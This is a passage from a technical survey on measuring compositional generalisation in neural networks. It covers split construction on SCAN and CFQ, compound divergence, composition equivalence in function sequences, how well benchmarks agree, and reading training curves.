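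The entailment check matters most when a model fails. Detkov and Thomson trained several kinds of network on two-step paths through worlds with 1,024 states, withholding 5% of the transitions. In a world where left and right undo each other, transformers that saw the intermediate state of each path fitted 100% of the training transitions but predicted only 0.4% of the withheld ones correctly. When Detkov and Thomson hid the intermediate states from the input, so that the networks had to work out the result of two actions at once, accuracy on withheld transitions rose to an average of 96% across three kinds of constraint and all the architectures. The paths were the same, so missing information cannot explain the earlier failure. Neither method worked for a fourth kind of constraint, in which repeating an action a few times leads back to the start, so the entailment check is the only evidence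 that this task was possible.

Entailed answers can also differ a lot in difficulty. Suppose that "forward" and "right" give the same result in either order, and the training data includes forward from 1 to 0, right from 0 to 2, and right from 1 to 3. Then forward from 3 must lead to 2. This inference takes one round, so its *proof depth* is 1. If one of the three known transitions is withheld and has to be inferred first, the depth is 2. Transformers trained on two-step paths with hidden intermediate states got 95% of the depth-1 transitions right, 49% at depth 2, 15% at depth 3 and 5% at depth 4. An average over all depths would depend heavily on how many transitions of each depth the test contained.

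Formal entailment is impractical for most language datasets, and researchers disagree about what to require instead. Moisio and colleagues discuss a 2019 proposal by Geiger and colleagues, under which a split is fair if training shows each operation applied to every kind of argument it takes in the test. By this standard, the test can use a new noun as a subject, because training contains other simple nouns as subjects, but it can't use "the cake on the table" as a subject if training has such phrases only as objects. Moisio and colleagues accept that the standard is sufficient but think it is stricter than necessary, since people readily understand sentences whose subject has a structure they have never met. The COGS training set determines the answer if one adds the constraint that all noun phrases are interchangeable, so the disagreement is about whether a model should be expected to assume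 this.

Keysers and colleagues settled for a manual check of questions that every network had failed in every run, such as "What sibling of M0 was M1's parent?", where M0 and M1 stand for names. The training set had 2,331 questions with "sibling of" a name and 1,222 with a name followed by "'s parent", but none with "What sibling". They judged, reasonably but without proof, that this was enough for a compositional learner.

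### Four ways to withhold

In SCAN's "jump" test, the training set contains one part, the command "jump", only in isolation. This kind of split is simple to build, but the results on "jump" showed that it is a severe test.

Another option is to withhold pairs whose members both occur in training with other partners, as on the grid, so the experimenter knows exactly what is missing. Bogin and colleagues withhold pairs of grammar rules in programs, for example every program in which "exists" comes directly under "and". Outside language, *Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) trains models on molecules with two carboxylic acid groups or two amine groups, and tests them on molecules of the same lengths with one group of each kind. Pairs that look different can be equivalent, so *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026)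 includes splits that keep equivalent combinations on the same side of the split.

Template splits withhold whole patterns. The experimenter replaces names and numbers with placeholders, so that "Who directed Movie1" and "Who directed Movie2" become the same template, and then randomly assigns each template to training or test. The method needs no grammar, so it suits questions written by people. But a new template may consist entirely of familiar pairs, which makes the test easier than it looks.

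Finally, one can train on short examples and test on longer or more deeply nested ones. Almost any dataset allows this, but failures are hard to interpret because a model may handle the new combinations and still fail to produce a longer output. On SCAN's length split, Keysers and colleagues measured 0% accuracy for two kinds of Transformer and about 14% for a recurrent network.

### Measuring the divergence of combinations

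All four methods rely on an intuition about which feature of the data matters. Keysers and colleagues wanted to measure directly how far the combinations differ between training and test, while keeping the parts alike. Let $p_k$ be the frequency of item $k$ in the training set and $q_k$ its frequency in the test set. The *Chernoff coefficient* measures how much two distributions overlap:

$$C_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\, q_k^{1-\alpha}$$

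It is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Subtracting it from 1 gives a divergence. Keysers and colleagues use different exponents for parts and combinations:

$$D_{\text{parts}} = 1 - C_{0.5}, \qquad D_{\text{combinations}} = 1 - C_{0.1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, training and test frequencies count equally, which suits the parts because their frequencies should match. With $\alpha = 0.1$, whether a combination occurs in training matters more than how often. For example, a combination that makes up half of the test set but only 1% of the training set adds $0.01^{0.1}\times 0.5^{0.9} \approx 0.34$ to the sum, compared with 0.5 if it made up half of both. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it would add only 0.07.

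A two-by-two example shows how strong this effect is:

| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| red circle | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| green square | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| red square | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| green circle | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Half of the pictures in each set are red and half are circles, so the part divergence is 0. The combination frequencies look very different, but the coefficient is

$$C_{0.1} = 2\,(0.4^{0.1}\times 0.1^{0.9}) + 2\,(0.1^{0.1}\times 0.4^{0.9}) \approx 2\,(0.115) + 2\,(0.348) \approx 0.926,$$

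and the divergence is only about 0.07. The combination term in the bound from the previous section gives a very different impression of the same data: it is 1.2 out of a possible 2, because it counts differences in frequency and gives no special weight to absence.

If training contains only red circles and green squares, and the test only the other two combinations, every product in the sum has a factor of zero, so the combination divergence is 1. The part frequencies still match, so the part divergence is 0. But colour and shape always change together in training, so the training data again don't determine the withheld answers. The three-by-three grid with six training cells has the same divergences (if all cells are equally common within each set), but its training data do determine the answers, so measuring divergence can't replace the entailment check.

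In CFQ, combinations come in many sizes, and small ones sit inside larger ones. To avoid counting the same thing twice, Keysers and colleagues give each combination $G$ a weight in each example:

$$w(G) = \max_{g}\Bigl(1 - \max_{G'} P(G'\mid G)\Bigr)$$

Here $g$ runs over the places where $G$ occurs in the example, $G'$ runs over the larger combinations that contain it there, and $P(G'\mid G)$ is the share of all occurrences of $G$ in the dataset that lie inside a $G'$. If $G$ only ever appears inside one larger combination, its weight is 0. A weight of 0.4 means some larger combination contains 60% of its occurrences. There are too many combinations to use them all, so the calculation takes a large sample and keeps those with the highest total weight.

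The search starts with empty training and test sets and adds examples to one or the other. At each step it picks the example that keeps both divergences closest to their targets. It can also remove examples, which helps it escape dead ends. The first example and some later choices are random, so repeated searches give different splits. A *maximum-divergence split* (MCD, for "maximum compound divergence") makes the combination divergence as high as possible while keeping the part divergence at or below 0.02.

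Keysers and colleagues applied the same two measures to older kinds of split:

| Split | CFQ: parts | CFQ: combinations | SCAN: parts | SCAN: combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.047 |
| Longer outputs | 0.033 | 0.176 | 0.034 | 0.437 |
| Longer inputs | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.106 | 0.380 |
| New output templates | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.221 |
| New input templates | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.240 |
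| Maximum divergence (three splits) | 0.020 | 0.694–0.713 | 0.014–0.020 | 0.734–0.736 |

By this measure, a template split of CFQ barely differs from a random one. Length splits change the combinations more, but they also change how common the parts are. The maximum-divergence splits also change more than the combinations. On CFQ, their training outputs are 16% to 27% shorter on average than their test outputs, and the training sets contain at most 8% of the output templates in the test sets.

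### Accuracy and divergence on CFQ

Keysers and colleagues trained a recurrent network, a Transformer and a variant called the Universal Transformer on about 96,000 CFQ questions. On random splits, all three scored above 95%, even with a tenth of the training data. On the maximum-divergence splits, they averaged 14.9%, 17.9% and 18.9% accuracy.

They also built splits with divergence from zero to about 0.7, the highest value they could reach, in steps of 0.1. Accuracy fell steadily as divergence rose. $R^2$, the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight-line fit accounts for, was between 0.81 and 0.88 for combination divergence, but only between 0.11 and 0.22 for the ratio of training to test lengths. So longer test questions were not the main reason these networks failed. The length split was an exception, with lower accuracy than its divergence would suggest.

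The fit is impressively close, but it describes averages over splits from the same search. The first maximum-divergence split of CFQ gave accuracies of 29% to 37%. Since the mean over all three splits was below 20%, the other two must have averaged near 10%, although all three had almost the same divergence.

Divergence is also more weakly related to difficulty on other datasets. Bogin and colleagues calculated a version of it for 124 splits of COVR, a set of artificial questions about animals, and 50 splits of Overnight, which covers several everyday subjects. Its correlation with the difficulty of a split was 0.36 on COVR and 0.60 on Overnight, equivalent to an $R^2$ of 0.13 and 0.36. Moisio and colleagues found that a greater variety of phrase types in training helps Transformers to generalise, and they argue that this conflicts with the idea that higher divergence makes a split harder.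 High divergence makes a demanding test more likely, but it doesn't reliably measure how difficult the test is.

### Unseen local structures

Divergence gives one number for a whole split, while Bogin and colleagues try to predict which test examples a model will get wrong. They first checked whether different models fail on the same examples by finetuning four pretrained language models on splits of five datasets. The four models were all right or all wrong on 75% to 87% of the test examples, far more often than if their errors had been independent. An example's difficulty therefore depended mostly on the example and the training set rather than on the particular model.

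Their explanation is about small pieces of the output program. They draw the program as a tree, with each function above its arguments, and also link neighbouring arguments. A *local structure* is a connected piece of this tree with two to four symbols. For example, one COVR split withholds programs in which "exists" comes directly under "or". All four models wrote one of these programs correctly up to where "exists" belonged, then each produced a different wrong symbol.

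An unseen structure is less of a problem if training contains a similar one. Two structures count as similar only if they have the same shape and differ in at most one symbol. The similarity then depends on how far the two differing symbols share the same neighbours. Suppose "exists" and "most" both occur under "and" and "or", and under nowhere else. Their parents overlap completely. If they share one of two distinct children, their children overlap by 50%, and their similarity is the average, 75%. The predicted easiness of a test program $u$ is

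$$\hat e(u) = \min_{s\,\in\,u}\ \max_{s'\,\in\,\text{training}} \mathrm{sim}(s,s').$$

The rule finds the closest training match for each structure in a program and scores the program's easiness by the worst of these matches. Bogin and colleagues evaluated the rule by AUC, the probability that a program the models got right receives a higher easiness than one they got wrong, where 50% is chance. The AUC was between 78% and 93% with the best structure size for each dataset. Predicting from length was no better than chance. The rule does not use the wording of the question, and it did worse on questions written by people, where ambiguity also causes errors.

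Experimenters can use the same idea to build hard splits by withholding a structure together with all similar structures, as long as every symbol still occurs in training. With structures made of a function and one of its arguments, the four models averaged 19.7% accuracy on COVR and 8.4% on Overnight, compared with 94.6% and 54.2% on template splits. When Bogin and colleagues withheld only half of the similar structures, accuracy was 92.6% on COVR and 38.6% on Overnight. Leaving some similar structures in training can therefore turn a very hard test into an easy one, at least on COVR. The exact figures warrant some caution because the 19.7% average on COVR comes from only four splits, with a standard deviation of about 35 points, and because Bogin and colleagues had already discarded splits that their rule predicted to be easy.

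### How many properties a test example shares with training

For images with labelled properties, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) describe a simpler way to control difficulty in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*. They count how many relevant properties a test example shares with the closest training example. The smallest number that a split allows is its *similarity index*, $c$. With $I$ relevant properties, the test is compositional when $0<c<I$. At $c=I$, it is an ordinary test on familiar combinations. At $c=0$, it is no longer compositional, because some test examples may have no property value that occurs in training.

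Suppose objects vary in size, shape and colour, with four values each, which gives 64 kinds. The experimenter marks one value of each property: small, cube and blue. For $c=2$, only small blue cubes go into the test set, and the training set still contains small red cubes, large blue cubes and small blue balls. For $c=1$, the ten kinds with at least two marked values go into the test set, so a small blue cube shares at most one property with any training object.

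At $c=2$, a model that has stored "small cube" as a single unit can still recognise a small blue cube, because it has seen small cubes in other colours. At $c=1$, it has never seen a small cube, so it needs to have learned size and shape separately to recognise one.

The general procedure goes through every set of $c+1$ properties and removes from training all examples that have marked values for every property in the set. It produces one split, so each model needs only one training run. The older approach trains a separate model for each pair of properties, so six properties require 15 runs.

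Camposampiero and colleagues trained over 5,000 vision models on six image datasets, varying $c$ while keeping the size and variety of the training data fixed. No model generalised properly at $c=0$, almost all were perfect at $c=I$, and accuracy mostly rose with $c$ in between. On two of the datasets, most models scored close to 100% on the compositional cases when $c$ was 2 or more, but did poorly at $c=1$. If a paper reports success on new combinations without stating $c$, its test may therefore have been fairly easy.

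At $c=1$, the one-run procedure gave accuracies 11.6 points lower on average than the pair-by-pair approach. It removes 40% of the data from training, compared with 10%, and its test examples can differ from the training examples in more properties. The broad ranking of model families was the same, so the one-run procedure seems adequate for comparing architectures, but not for comparing its scores with older ones.

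The size, number and position of the withheld blocks also matter. Larger blocks leave fewer examples and less variety in training. Position matters for properties with a natural order, such as object size. If the withheld combinations involve medium-sized objects, a model may succeed by interpolating between small and large ones, but it cannot do this if the withheld combinations involve the smallest objects.

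### Why scores from different splits are not comparable

Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, ran six kinds of model on 18 splits of four datasets. The table gives exact-match accuracy for three of the models on SCAN and on GeoQuery, a set of human-written geography questions. T5 is a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, while the other two were trained only on the dataset itself.

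| Split | Recurrent network | Transformer | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, random | 99.9 | 100.0 | 94.9 |
| SCAN, "jump" only alone | 0.4 | 0.1 | 95.0 |
| SCAN, "turn left" only alone | 61.1 | 64.8 | 70.3 |
| SCAN, maximum divergence (three splits) | 5.9–8.7 | 0.7–1.2 | 11.1–34.1 |
| SCAN, longer outputs | 15.3 | 0.0 | 14.1 |
| GeoQuery, random | 74.0 | 82.3 | 92.5 |
| GeoQuery, new templates | 46.5 | 56.7 | 91.0 |
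| GeoQuery, maximum divergence | 35.8 | 37.9 | 54.1 |
| GeoQuery, longer outputs | 18.5 | 22.0 | 41.1 |

The Transformer's score on withheld combinations ranges from 0% to 65%, depending on the split. The models' ranking also changes, with the recurrent network beating the Transformer on longer outputs in SCAN but losing to it in GeoQuery. Pretraining alone doesn't explain T5's success on "jump", since BART is also pretrained and scored 0.4% there. Random-split scores differ too, so a score of 57% on new GeoQuery templates should be compared with the random-split score of 82%, not with 100%.

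Sun and colleagues used Kendall's $\tau$ to measure how closely each pair of splits agreed in ranking the six models. A $\tau$ of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relationship and −1 means opposite rankings. The average was 0.22, which means that two splits put a given pair of models in the same order about 61% of the time (ignoring ties). Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits reached 0.7. Part of the disagreement is noise, because rankings from the same split with different random seeds had an average $\tau$ of only 0.76.

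Splits that withheld combinations by the same method on different datasets agreed slightly less (average $\tau$ of 0.32) than splits that used different methods on the same dataset (0.38). Several of the highest values were between a random split and a compositional one, such as 0.84 between the random split of GeoQuery and the new-template split of Spider, a set of database questions. For those pairs, the models ranked in nearly the same order on the compositional split as on an ordinary test from another dataset.

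## Checking that the withheld combinations are new

A withheld combination can be new in form but compute the same function as a combination in the training data. Suppose a model trains on a program that sorts the letters of a string and then returns the most frequent one, with ties broken alphabetically. The test program finds the most frequent letter first and then sorts, an order that never occurs in training. The two programs still give the same output for every string, because sorting doesn't change which letter is most frequent and a single letter needs no sorting. A model that stored the training program as one unit can therefore get the right answers by treating the test program as another name for it.

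Pruthi, D'Amour, Yuan and Jensen call this *composition equivalence* in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*. A sequence of functions $f_1,\dots,f_k$ turns an input $x$ into $F(x) = f_k(\dots f_1(x))$. Two sequences $F$ and $F'$ are equivalent on a set of inputs $S$ if $F(x)=F'(x)$ for every $x$ in $S$. If $A$ is the set of training sequences and $B$ the set of test sequences, the *degree of shared equivalence* is the share of test sequences that have an equivalent in training:

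$$\delta = \frac{|\{F\in B : F \text{ is equivalent to some } F'\in A\}|}{|B|}$$

The usual check is that $A$ and $B$ have no sequence in common. A split can pass this check with any value of $\delta$ from 0 to 1.

### Random mappings and string functions

Pruthi and colleagues built two datasets that differ in how many equivalences they contain. Both have six functions and use strings of six different letters as inputs. In the dataset of random mappings, each function replaces every letter with another one according to its own fixed random table. Two sequences of such tables almost never combine into the same table, and no duplicates were found when every pair of sequences was compared on 1,000 strings.

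The other dataset uses ordinary string functions: sort the letters, shift each letter one place along the alphabet (z becomes a), return the most frequent letter, keep only the vowels, join two strings, or join them without repeated letters. Many combinations of these functions are equivalent, some only approximately. For example, sorting and shifting give the same result in either order unless the string contains a z, because sorting first leaves the resulting a at the end of the string. A random string of six different letters has no z with probability 20/26, so the two orders agree on 77% of such strings.

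The models were small three-layer Transformers, trained from scratch on 100,000 examples. Each example gives the names of the functions and the input. A *direct* model learns to write only the final output, while a *step-by-step* model also writes the result after each function. Sequences use each function at most once, so there are 30 sequences of two functions and 720 of six, and the basic experiments put 80% of them in the training set. After 100 to 200 epochs, the models had 100% accuracy on the training examples and 90% to 100% on new strings with the same sequences.

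### From 0% to nearly 100% by adding a function that does nothing

On withheld sequences of random mappings, the direct models scored 0% at every length from two to six. Missing information does not explain this, at least for pairs. If training lacks "mapping 1, then mapping 2", the answer still follows from three other pairs:

$$f_2f_1 = (f_2f_3)\,(f_4f_3)^{-1}\,(f_4f_1)$$

This means applying "1 then 4", undoing "3 then 4", and then applying "3 then 2". Almost any random split leaves the pairs needed for this in training, for some choice of mappings 3 and 4. But a direct model can instead fit the training data by memorising a separate 26-letter table for each of the 24 training pairs.

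Pruthi and colleagues then added an identity function, which returns its input unchanged, and used it to pad every sequence to a length of seven. The direct models' accuracy on withheld sequences became nearly perfect. With six mappings and one identity, the identity can go in any of seven places without changing the result, so every sequence has six equivalents. Under a random 80/20 split, the chance that all six equivalents of a withheld sequence are also withheld is below one in 10,000. The models had to learn that the identity's position doesn't matter, but they almost never had to work out a new function.

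In controlled splits of the same data, the direct models needed four or five members of a class in training before they generalised to the rest. Those that encoded each symbol's absolute position stopped improving once about half the classes were shared, and most of their errors were on sequences that began with the identity.

For the string functions, Pruthi and colleagues varied $\delta$ while keeping the test set the same size. With sequences of six functions, accuracy was 0.4% when no test sequences had an equivalent in training, 10% when half did, 45% when 70% did, and 78% when all did. Finetuned versions of Gemma 3 1B, a pretrained language model, showed the same rise, and a twelve-layer Transformer followed the same pattern as the small one on random splits.

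They conclude that a shared equivalent is necessary but not sufficient for a direct model to succeed. It is clearly not sufficient, given the 10% score at half sharing. "Necessary" is slightly too strong, because in a variant of the experiment accuracy on classes without a training member ranged from 0% to 20%.

### How a lax check inflates the score

Many of the string sequences agree on some inputs but not all, so the experimenter has to decide how much agreement counts. Pruthi and colleagues ran every pair of sequences on 1,000 random inputs and recorded the share of matching outputs. They linked two sequences if this share exceeded a threshold, and treated all sequences connected by links, directly or through others, as one class. Their main threshold was only 1%. They then repeated the experiment with higher ones:

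| Agreement needed to count as equivalent | Direct models' accuracy with no sharing | Accuracy with full sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

The middle column should measure performance on new functions, but it rises from 4% to 84% as the check gets weaker. Sorting and shifting show why. Applying them in either order gives the same output on 77% of inputs, so a 95% threshold puts the two orders in different classes. One order can then appear in training and the other in the test, even in a split that is supposed to share no equivalents. A model that gives the training answer will be right on 77% of the test strings. Someone using only the 95% threshold would conclude that direct models handle new functions well and that sharing equivalents adds just 7 points.

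A very low threshold also has drawbacks. At 1%, the 720 sequences of six functions fall into only 14 classes, and because links form chains, two members of a class may rarely agree. The classes also differ in how their sequences end. One class of 38 mostly ends with a join and then a shift, while another of 24 ends with the two kinds of join. Assigning whole classes to training or test therefore changes which functions come last, which may explain some of the fall from 84% to 4%. The 0% on random mappings is cleaner evidence because it came from an ordinary random split with no such imbalance.

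### Familiar functions in unfamiliar positions

The position of a function can matter even when no equivalences are involved. Pruthi and colleagues measure this with two *coverage shifts*. Let $p_j(i)$ be the share of training sequences with function $i$ in position $j$, and $q_j(i)$ the same share in the test set. Let $p(i,i')$ and $q(i,i')$ be the shares of neighbouring pairs in which $i'$ directly follows $i$. Then

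$$D_{\text{position}} = \frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_i q_j(i)\log\frac{q_j(i)}{p_j(i)}, \qquad D_{\text{pair}} = \sum_{i,i'} q(i,i')\log\frac{q(i,i')}{p(i,i')}$$

Both are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which are 0 when the training and test distributions match. Suppose only two functions come first, and "sort" does so in 10% of training sequences but 50% of test sequences. The first position then contributes $0.5\log 5 + 0.5\log(0.5/0.9) \approx 0.51$ before averaging. If "sort" never came first in training, the divergence would be infinite.

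To create a position shift, the training set favoured half of the functions at each position and the test set favoured the other half. Accuracy fell steadily as the shift grew, for both direct and step-by-step models. This matters most for the step-by-step models, which had been nearly perfect on withheld sequences in the random splits. Those with absolute position encodings were more sensitive than those with relative encodings, especially on random mappings. Shifts in neighbouring pairs reduced accuracy less there, and only when some test pairs were missing from training altogether.

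Biased sampling also reduced the variety of the training data, from 360 different sequences to 50 at the strongest setting. Pruthi and colleagues therefore trained comparison models on equally few sequences, sampled without the bias. The position shift accounted for nearly all of the loss in performance on random mappings, while lower variety explained part of the loss on string functions.

Equivalences also made the step-by-step models' scores harder to interpret. On string functions, these models often reached the right final output through wrong intermediate results. On random mappings without equivalences, accuracy on the final output was identical to accuracy on the whole chain of results. An experimenter who has intermediate results should therefore score them too.

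### Solutions to the same programming problem

Real programs also have equivalents, because people solve the same problem in different ways. LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark drawn from programming-contest websites, includes a task in which the model reads a program and an input and predicts the output. Pruthi and colleagues chose nine functions from it with six human-written solutions each. They finetuned Llama 3 8B, a pretrained language model, on 100,000 examples, and added four of the six solutions for none, five or all nine of the functions while keeping the total number of examples the same.

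Accuracy on the remaining solutions rose substantially when the finetuning data included other solutions to the same problem, and barely rose otherwise. Replacing the function names with random strings did not remove the effect, so the model was not simply linking names to outputs. Accuracy on a few functions improved even without leaked solutions, perhaps because the data contained similar functions under other names.

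This evidence is weaker than that from the controlled experiments. Two solutions to one problem often share wording and structure as well as behaviour, and Pruthi and colleagues could not control the length, order or coverage of the operations. They do not claim that equivalence is the only cause. They also had to assume that Llama's pretraining had not included this kind of task. They leave open how their findings extend to programs with branches or nested structure, since the artificial datasets contain only simple sequences.

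### Grouping programs by what they do

The check itself is easy to reuse for any dataset whose combinations can be executed:

1. Run every candidate program on the same large sample of inputs, drawn in the way the test will draw them.
2. For each pair of programs, calculate the share of inputs on which the outputs match.
3. Link the pairs above a low threshold, and put all connected programs in one group.
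4. Assign whole groups to training or test.
5. Compare the positions and neighbours of each function in the two sets, and adjust the split if they differ a lot.
6. Repeat with a few other thresholds and report all the scores.

For 720 programs and 1,000 inputs, this takes 720,000 short runs and about 259,000 comparisons. A very small sample can miss partial agreement. Two programs that agree on 5% of inputs will show no match on ten random inputs about 60% of the time. In the string dataset, sample size made little difference to the strict split, where accuracy stayed below 2% for samples of 10 to 10,000 inputs.

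Researchers in program synthesis had guarded against a similar problem for years before Pruthi and colleagues described composition equivalence as a previously unknown driver of compositional generalisation. In program synthesis, the model receives inputs with their outputs and has to write the program. *Learning to Combine Per-Example Solutions for Neural Program Synthesis* (2021) checks that no test program is functionally equivalent to any training program. *ExeDec* (2023) points out that a task made from a withheld kind of program may also have a solution of a familiar kind, so a model could solve it without generalising. For one of its two datasets, it therefore enumerates all programs up to a maximum length and keeps a test task only if all its shortest solutions are of the withheld kind. A longer solution of a familiar kind can still exist, and detecting one is extremely difficult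 in general.

The benefit of equivalent programs is less clear in program synthesis. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, enumerated about 7 million arithmetic programs and grouped them by their outputs on 10,000 inputs. When they kept only the shortest program in each group, the highest share of tasks solved at the first attempt fell from 30.5% to 2.4%. They call the alternative programs a crutch for the model, but the training set shrank from 1,000,000 programs to 100,000 at the same time, which could also explain the fall.

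Another experiment by Voigt and colleagues suggests the opposite. They trained models on programs with typical behaviour and tested them on programs with unusual behaviour. Equivalent programs behave identically, so none of these test programs had an equivalent in training. The models solved 13.1% of them, the same share as for new programs with typical behaviour, some of which could have had equivalents in training. Testing on programs with an unfamiliar structure did lower the success rate, from 18.8% to 13.0%. The results may differ from those of the string experiments because the model here has to write the program, so an unfamiliar structure makes its output unfamiliar.

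### Recognising equivalents as an ability

One could object that recognising that two programs are equivalent is useful. A programmer who sees that a sorting step is redundant understands the program better than one who carries it out. The direct models also had to apply what they learned to sequences they had never seen, which a lookup table can't do.

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) studies a related ability, learning that two input fragments are interchangeable because they led to the same outputs in shared contexts. The paper treats this as genuine generalisation with a definite boundary. Success depended on how many training contexts had shown that the fragments were interchangeable, and Transformers seemed to form similar internal representations of such fragments.

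The random mappings show the limits of this ability. A direct model could learn that an identity function's position can change, but it could not combine two known mappings into a new one. The string models may also have relied on simple cues, such as the typical endings of a class, rather than understanding. It therefore makes sense to report separate scores for test programs with and without an equivalent in training. The second score is the relevant one for judging whether a model can compute a new function from known parts.

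### Whether benchmarks agree

Even a benchmark without hidden equivalents may measure a different ability from another benchmark. Sun and colleagues found that six models ranked in very different orders across 18 splits, and they tested several explanations. One was that artificial data behave differently from text written by people. Pairs of splits from human-written datasets had an average Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.54, which means they put two given models in the same order about 77% of the time. The average was 0.22 for pairs from artificial datasets and 0.19 for mixed pairs, or about 60% of the time in both cases. The human-written pairs agreed better even though a smaller share of them came from a single dataset.

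Model rankings agreed little even when the datasets used the same kind of split. Splits that test on longer examples exist, or are easy to make, for all four datasets, but the average $\tau$ between their rankings was only 0.16, with values from −0.09 between GeoQuery and SCAN to 0.54 between GeoQuery and COGS. Agreement between two splits was unrelated to the average score on them, so difficulty did not explain the pattern either. Each $\tau$ is rough because it rests on six models and therefore only 15 comparisons, but the averages are low enough that a ranking from one benchmark is a poor guide to the ranking on another.

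The reversals can be large. Neural-BTG, one of the six models, has a grammar component designed for compositional tasks. It got 79% of GeoQuery questions right on a random split, close to the ordinary Transformer's 82%, but only 12% of SCAN commands, where the Transformer scored 100%.

### From artificial data to natural text

*Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?* (Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov, 2021) tests whether a change that raises scores on an artificial benchmark also helps with natural text. Modifying the Transformer's attention raised its accuracy on SCAN's "jump" split from 3.4% to 43.0%. In German-to-English translation, where training data are plentiful, the modified model's BLEU score (a measure of overlap with reference translations) was 34.66, against 34.64 for the ordinary Transformer. Between English and Nepali or Sinhala, where data are scarce, the modification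 raised BLEU by 4% to 13%, but the scores were very low to begin with, and the largest gain was from 4.43 to 5.01.

Chaabouni and colleagues also built a compositional split of real text. French puts some adjectives before the noun and others after it. In training, "response" occurred with only one adjective, "specific", which follows the noun in French. The test sentences contained phrases such as "new response", where the French adjective comes first. The modified model got both the noun and the adjective right 14% more often, in relative terms. So the improvement on SCAN carried over, but mainly where the training data lacked examples or combinations. Another modification raised the "jump" score to 25.7% but made German translation worse.

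Natural text can also be easier for a model than SCAN. Bastings and colleagues added one sentence with an invented word, "I am daxy", to English–French training data. Their network then correctly translated 70.8% of new sentences containing "daxy", although their networks had failed on "jump" in SCAN. Lake and Baroni reported only 12.5% on the same translation test, so the training method probably matters too.

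Systems designed around grammar also have mixed results. Weißenhorn, Donatelli and Koller (2022), in *Compositional generalization with a broad-coverage semantic parser*, describe a method that scored perfectly on SCAN but very low on GeoQuery and Spider. Their own system, which first predicts a fragment of meaning for each word and then how the fragments connect, already worked well on natural text. It reached 98% on the new combinations in COGS with pretrained word representations and an enlarged training set. With the standard training set it averaged 78%, and the runs varied widely. They still consider it unclear how accuracy on artificial datasets transfers to natural language.

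Recent work on language models gives stronger evidence that *training* on artificial data can help. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) generated puzzles about fictional people, such as finding the nephew of a friend of someone with a certain hobby. They finetuned models on these puzzles with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, improved by 56% to 131% in relative terms on question sets based on real documents. The puzzles contained no facts about the real world, so the model must have improved at using the facts in the documents it was given. But supervised finetuning on worked solutions to the puzzles improved performance only on the puzzles, and reinforcement learning on real questions worked better than reinforcement learning on fictional ones.

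The content of the artificial task also matters. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models on operations such as inserting an item into a list. Training on single operations did not reliably help with sequences of them, but training on sequences generally helped with single operations. A pilot study on real tool-calling benchmarks, in which a model must use external software, gave preliminary evidence of the same asymmetry.

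## Reading training, validation and test curves epoch by epoch

A final score does not show whether a model was still improving when training stopped. To find out, the experimenter has to evaluate the model repeatedly during training, using the same samples each time from three sets: the training data, unseen examples of familiar combinations (the in-distribution validation set) and withheld combinations (the compositional test set). Recording both loss and exact match for all three is useful because the loss can change while exact match stays at zero. On withheld combinations, loss and exact match can also rise together, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss may not have the highest exact match.

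Scores for the separate parts are useful too. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained image generators on four of the eight possible combinations of two shapes, two colours and two sizes. They scored each generated picture by multiplying three probabilities, one for each property being right. The product is 0.125 when each probability is 0.5, 0.34 when each is 0.7, and 0.73 when each is 0.9. A model that has mastered shape and size but always gets the colour wrong scores 0, and its score jumps as soon as it learns colour. So a sudden rise on a combination may come from steady progress on its parts, which a separate curve for each part would show. The generators also learned withheld combinations that differed from a training picture in one property before those that differed in two, so an average over all withheld combinations would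 have mixed early and late curves.

One run is not enough to judge accuracy on withheld combinations. When Abramov trained the colour-and-shape classifier on partial-credit labels from the start, accuracy averaged 71% on one withheld combination and 57% on the other, but individual runs, which differed only in their random starting weights, ranged from below 10% to above 90%.

Some papers count epochs on the horizontal axis and others count steps, where a step is one update of the weights from one batch. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, 100,000 examples in batches of 512 make about 195 steps per epoch. Important changes can come after a hundred times as much training as it takes to fit the training data, so a logarithmic axis is usually best. Evaluating at every doubling takes only 14 evaluations from epoch 1 to epoch 8,192, but it would miss a score that rises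 and falls in between, so it is safer to add evaluations at regular intervals.

### Curves that rise together and curves that stay flat

In the best case, all three accuracy curves rise together, as they did for the string functions in the previous section. (For the random mappings, accuracy on withheld sequences stayed at 0% throughout.) Many of the withheld sequences of string functions had equivalents in training, so the rising curves show that the model succeeds on this test set, but not that it can compute new functions.

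A compositional curve at zero shows that one training recipe has failed so far. The wrong answers provide more information. Detkov and Thomson examined the errors of networks that had learned to move between the states of a small artificial world but failed on withheld moves. In 64% of these errors, the network gave the state that a different action leads to from the same starting point, a pattern that the training data contradicted at almost every state. The share was 58% for transformers and highest, at 90%, for one kind of recurrent network. So the networks were not guessing at random, even though their accuracy was no better than chance.

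### Two-hop questions and the late rise

Delayed generalisation, or "grokking", first drew attention in 2022 in small arithmetic tasks. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, found it in two-hop questions, which link two stored facts through an entity that the question does not name. For example, answering "In what year was Barack's wife born?" requires combining "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". The model has to answer without writing out the intermediate step.

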